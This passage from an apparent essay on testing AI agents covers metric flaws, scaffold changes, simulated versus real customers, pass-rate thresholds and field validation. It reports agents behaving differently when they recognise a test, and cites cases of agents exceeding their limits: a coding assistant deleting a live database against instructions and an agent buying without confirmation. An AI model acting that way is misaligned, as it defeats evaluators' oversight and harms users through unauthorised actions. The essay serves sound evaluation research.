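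The "meltdown" measure is meant to detect agents that have stopped working coherently. It flags an agent when its choice of tools over five calls becomes too varied, which at the study's threshold means at least four different tools. An agent working sensibly could be flagged for searching a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the program. The measure would also miss an agent stuck repeating the same call. Two of the best models had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, at 19% and 13% of trials, but they may just have used a wider range of tools.

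The study provides less evidence about consistency than its title suggests, because its "reliability rank" orders models by pass@1 on the longest tasks, not by pass^3. It also stopped any trial that used more than 120,000 input tokens, so some long tasks may have failed because of that limit. It left out the proprietary models that many companies use.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

Even a test with long enough tasks may be more clearly defined than the work it represents. METR gives its human testers and agents complete instructions and a clear measure of success, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee who doesn't yet know the project. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when code did the scoring.

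*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed tests for AI systems in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

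In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap by estimating time horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index and comparing them with horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference may come from converting index scores to time horizons, or from how the companies define a task and a success. But even if the true ratio were ten, a seven-hour horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to about 40 minutes at work.

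Scores can also fall because the scaffold changes. When Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad for recording observations, no model's partial-credit score improved on the two longer bands. Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71, perhaps because writing and rereading notes used up its steps and tokens. If the airline adds a memory feature between testing and launch, it hasn't tested the agent that its passengers will use.

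The airline's passengers may also differ from the simulated ones. Suppose the agent passes 95% of simple refunds and 60% of complicated ones, and the test contains four simple requests for every complicated one. The pass rate is 88%. If most passengers with simple requests use the website's refund button, half of the requests that reach the agent may be complicated, which would lower its success rate to 77.5%. The airline can correct for this by weighting the pass rate for each kind of request by how often it occurs in practice, but only for the kinds that the test includes. Real passengers also phrase their requests in more ways than a script does, and rewording alone reduced the accuracy of some of Princeton's agents by up to a quarter.

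### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. The clues can be obvious, such as a passenger named Test User, an email address at example.com or a file path that contains the name of a public test. Recent system cards, the reports developers publish with each major model, describe models that sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. A model might also treat a test differently without saying so in its reasoning.

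Suppose the agent recognises the test in 40% of trials and then follows the airline's rules more carefully, passing 95% of the time. In the other trials it passes 85%. The measured pass rate is

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.89

If the agent never mistakes real passengers for a test, it will succeed with 85% of them. The test could also understate performance in use, since an agent that treats passengers as simulated may not verify their identity.

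Recognizing that a task is a test probably distorts some results more than others. It doesn't help an agent that can't work out the right fare, unless the agent can also find or remember the answer. It matters more when the agent could act rightly or wrongly, such as by waiting for a passenger's confirmation or skipping it. Success criteria that list forbidden actions are therefore more susceptible to this distortion than those that check only a calculation.

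Comparing trials in which the agent mentions being tested with trials in which it doesn't gives only weak evidence of whether recognising a test changes its performance, because artificial-looking tasks may also be easier or harder. A better method is to write two versions of each task, one with obvious clues that it is a test and one with realistic names, dates and clutter, and run both the same number of times. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in the pass rate would take several hundred trials of each version. If the pass rates are equal, the obvious clues don't affect performance, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. The airline can reduce that risk by replaying old passenger requests on a copy of its real system.

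### What pass rate is enough

The pass rate an agent needs depends heavily on whether a person checks its work. Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to answer a complaint, or three minutes to review the agent's draft, and writes the answer from scratch if the draft is bad. With a pass rate of p, each complaint takes an average of 3 + (1 − p) × 10 minutes. This is less than ten whenever p is above 30%, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time.

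This assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. If the agent gets 10% of replies wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of passengers still receive a wrong answer. The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves, since people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully. The airline can measure the catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue.

When an agent's work takes effect directly, the cost of a mistake determines the threshold. If a correct action saves an amount B and a wrong one costs C, the agent is worth using when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

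p > C / (B + C)

Suppose an airline's agent saves $4 of staff time with each correct refund. If a wrong refund costs $10 to fix, the agent has to succeed more than 71% of the time to save money overall. The threshold rises to 98% if a mistake costs $200, and to 99.98% if the mistake is a data leak that costs $20,000. The airline can lower the threshold by making mistakes less expensive, for example by holding each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it.

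Most agents make both minor and serious mistakes, and a single pass rate doesn't show how many of each. Rabanser and colleagues list failures by agents that had looked capable in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. The researchers treat safety as a hard constraint and cite SIL 4 as a model. This industrial standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they propose a range of 99.9% to 99.999%, one of the few numerical proposals for agents. Hong's comparison with employees provides a different kind of minimum, based on the quality of the work that the agent would replace.

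A modest target already requires a lot of testing. Suppose the airline wants a 90% chance that the agent will handle the next eight requests correctly. The pass rate has to satisfy p⁸ = 0.90, so p is 0.90^(1/8), or 98.7%. By the rule for clean records, the number of trials that supports this with 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.987) ≈ 228

using the unrounded value of p. All 228 trials have to pass, on requests drawn at random from those the agent will receive. With one failure, the airline would need 361 trials.

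The agent needs a true pass rate of about 99.9% to have an 80% chance of passing all 228. With a true pass rate of 98.7%, it would get about 130 of 10,000 daily requests wrong.

### The case against fixed thresholds

A single minimum for all agents would be hard to defend, because the thresholds in the examples above range from 30% to 99.98% within one airline. A 99% minimum would rule out a useful drafting assistant and allow an agent that leaks the data of one passenger in a hundred.

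A minimum pass rate also gives developers a reason to make tests easier. A developer who needs 99% can remove the hardest tasks without changing the criterion, the checker or the number of trials.

People would also miss many such thresholds. According to Ord, METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If staff get 4% of refunds wrong, requiring 99% accuracy from an agent could mean rejecting one that makes fewer mistakes than they do. A higher standard for the agent might still be reasonable, because it can repeat one misunderstanding with thousands of passengers before anyone notices, whereas staff tend to make different mistakes from one another.

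Instead of setting a threshold, an airline could extend the agent's authority gradually. The agent might draft refunds for a month, then issue those under $50, then larger ones, with staff auditing a sample at each stage. This would provide evidence from real passengers, which no test can do. But each stage still needs a rule for moving to the next, and the airline should write that rule in advance for the same reasons it should write success criteria in advance. The airline can set its own threshold for each kind of action, based on how serious a mistake would be, even if it rejects a universal one.

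### Field data that would settle the question

To find out whether test scores predict outcomes, researchers would need both for the same agents. Companies would have to record each agent's pass rate before launch, keep the model and scaffold fixed for a while, and then check a random sample of its real work against the same success criterion. They would also need to report how many requests the agent handled, how long the work would take a person, how severe each failure was, and whether anyone reviewed the result before it took effect.

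Complaints can't replace the random sample, because a passenger who receives $40 too little may write to the airline, but one who receives $40 too much probably won't. Staff would have to examine cases that nobody has complained about, preferably without knowing which agent handled them or what it reported.

An experiment would give clearer evidence than records alone. The airline could randomly assign incoming requests to two agents that scored 90% and 95% on the test, so that neither is favored with easier requests. If the five-point difference carries over, checking about 430 requests from each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting it. One experiment would show whether the higher-scoring agent was also better for this airline's passengers. To learn whether scores predict outcomes in general, researchers would need dozens of such comparisons across companies, task lengths and kinds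 of work, including comparisons where the difference in test scores did not carry over to use.
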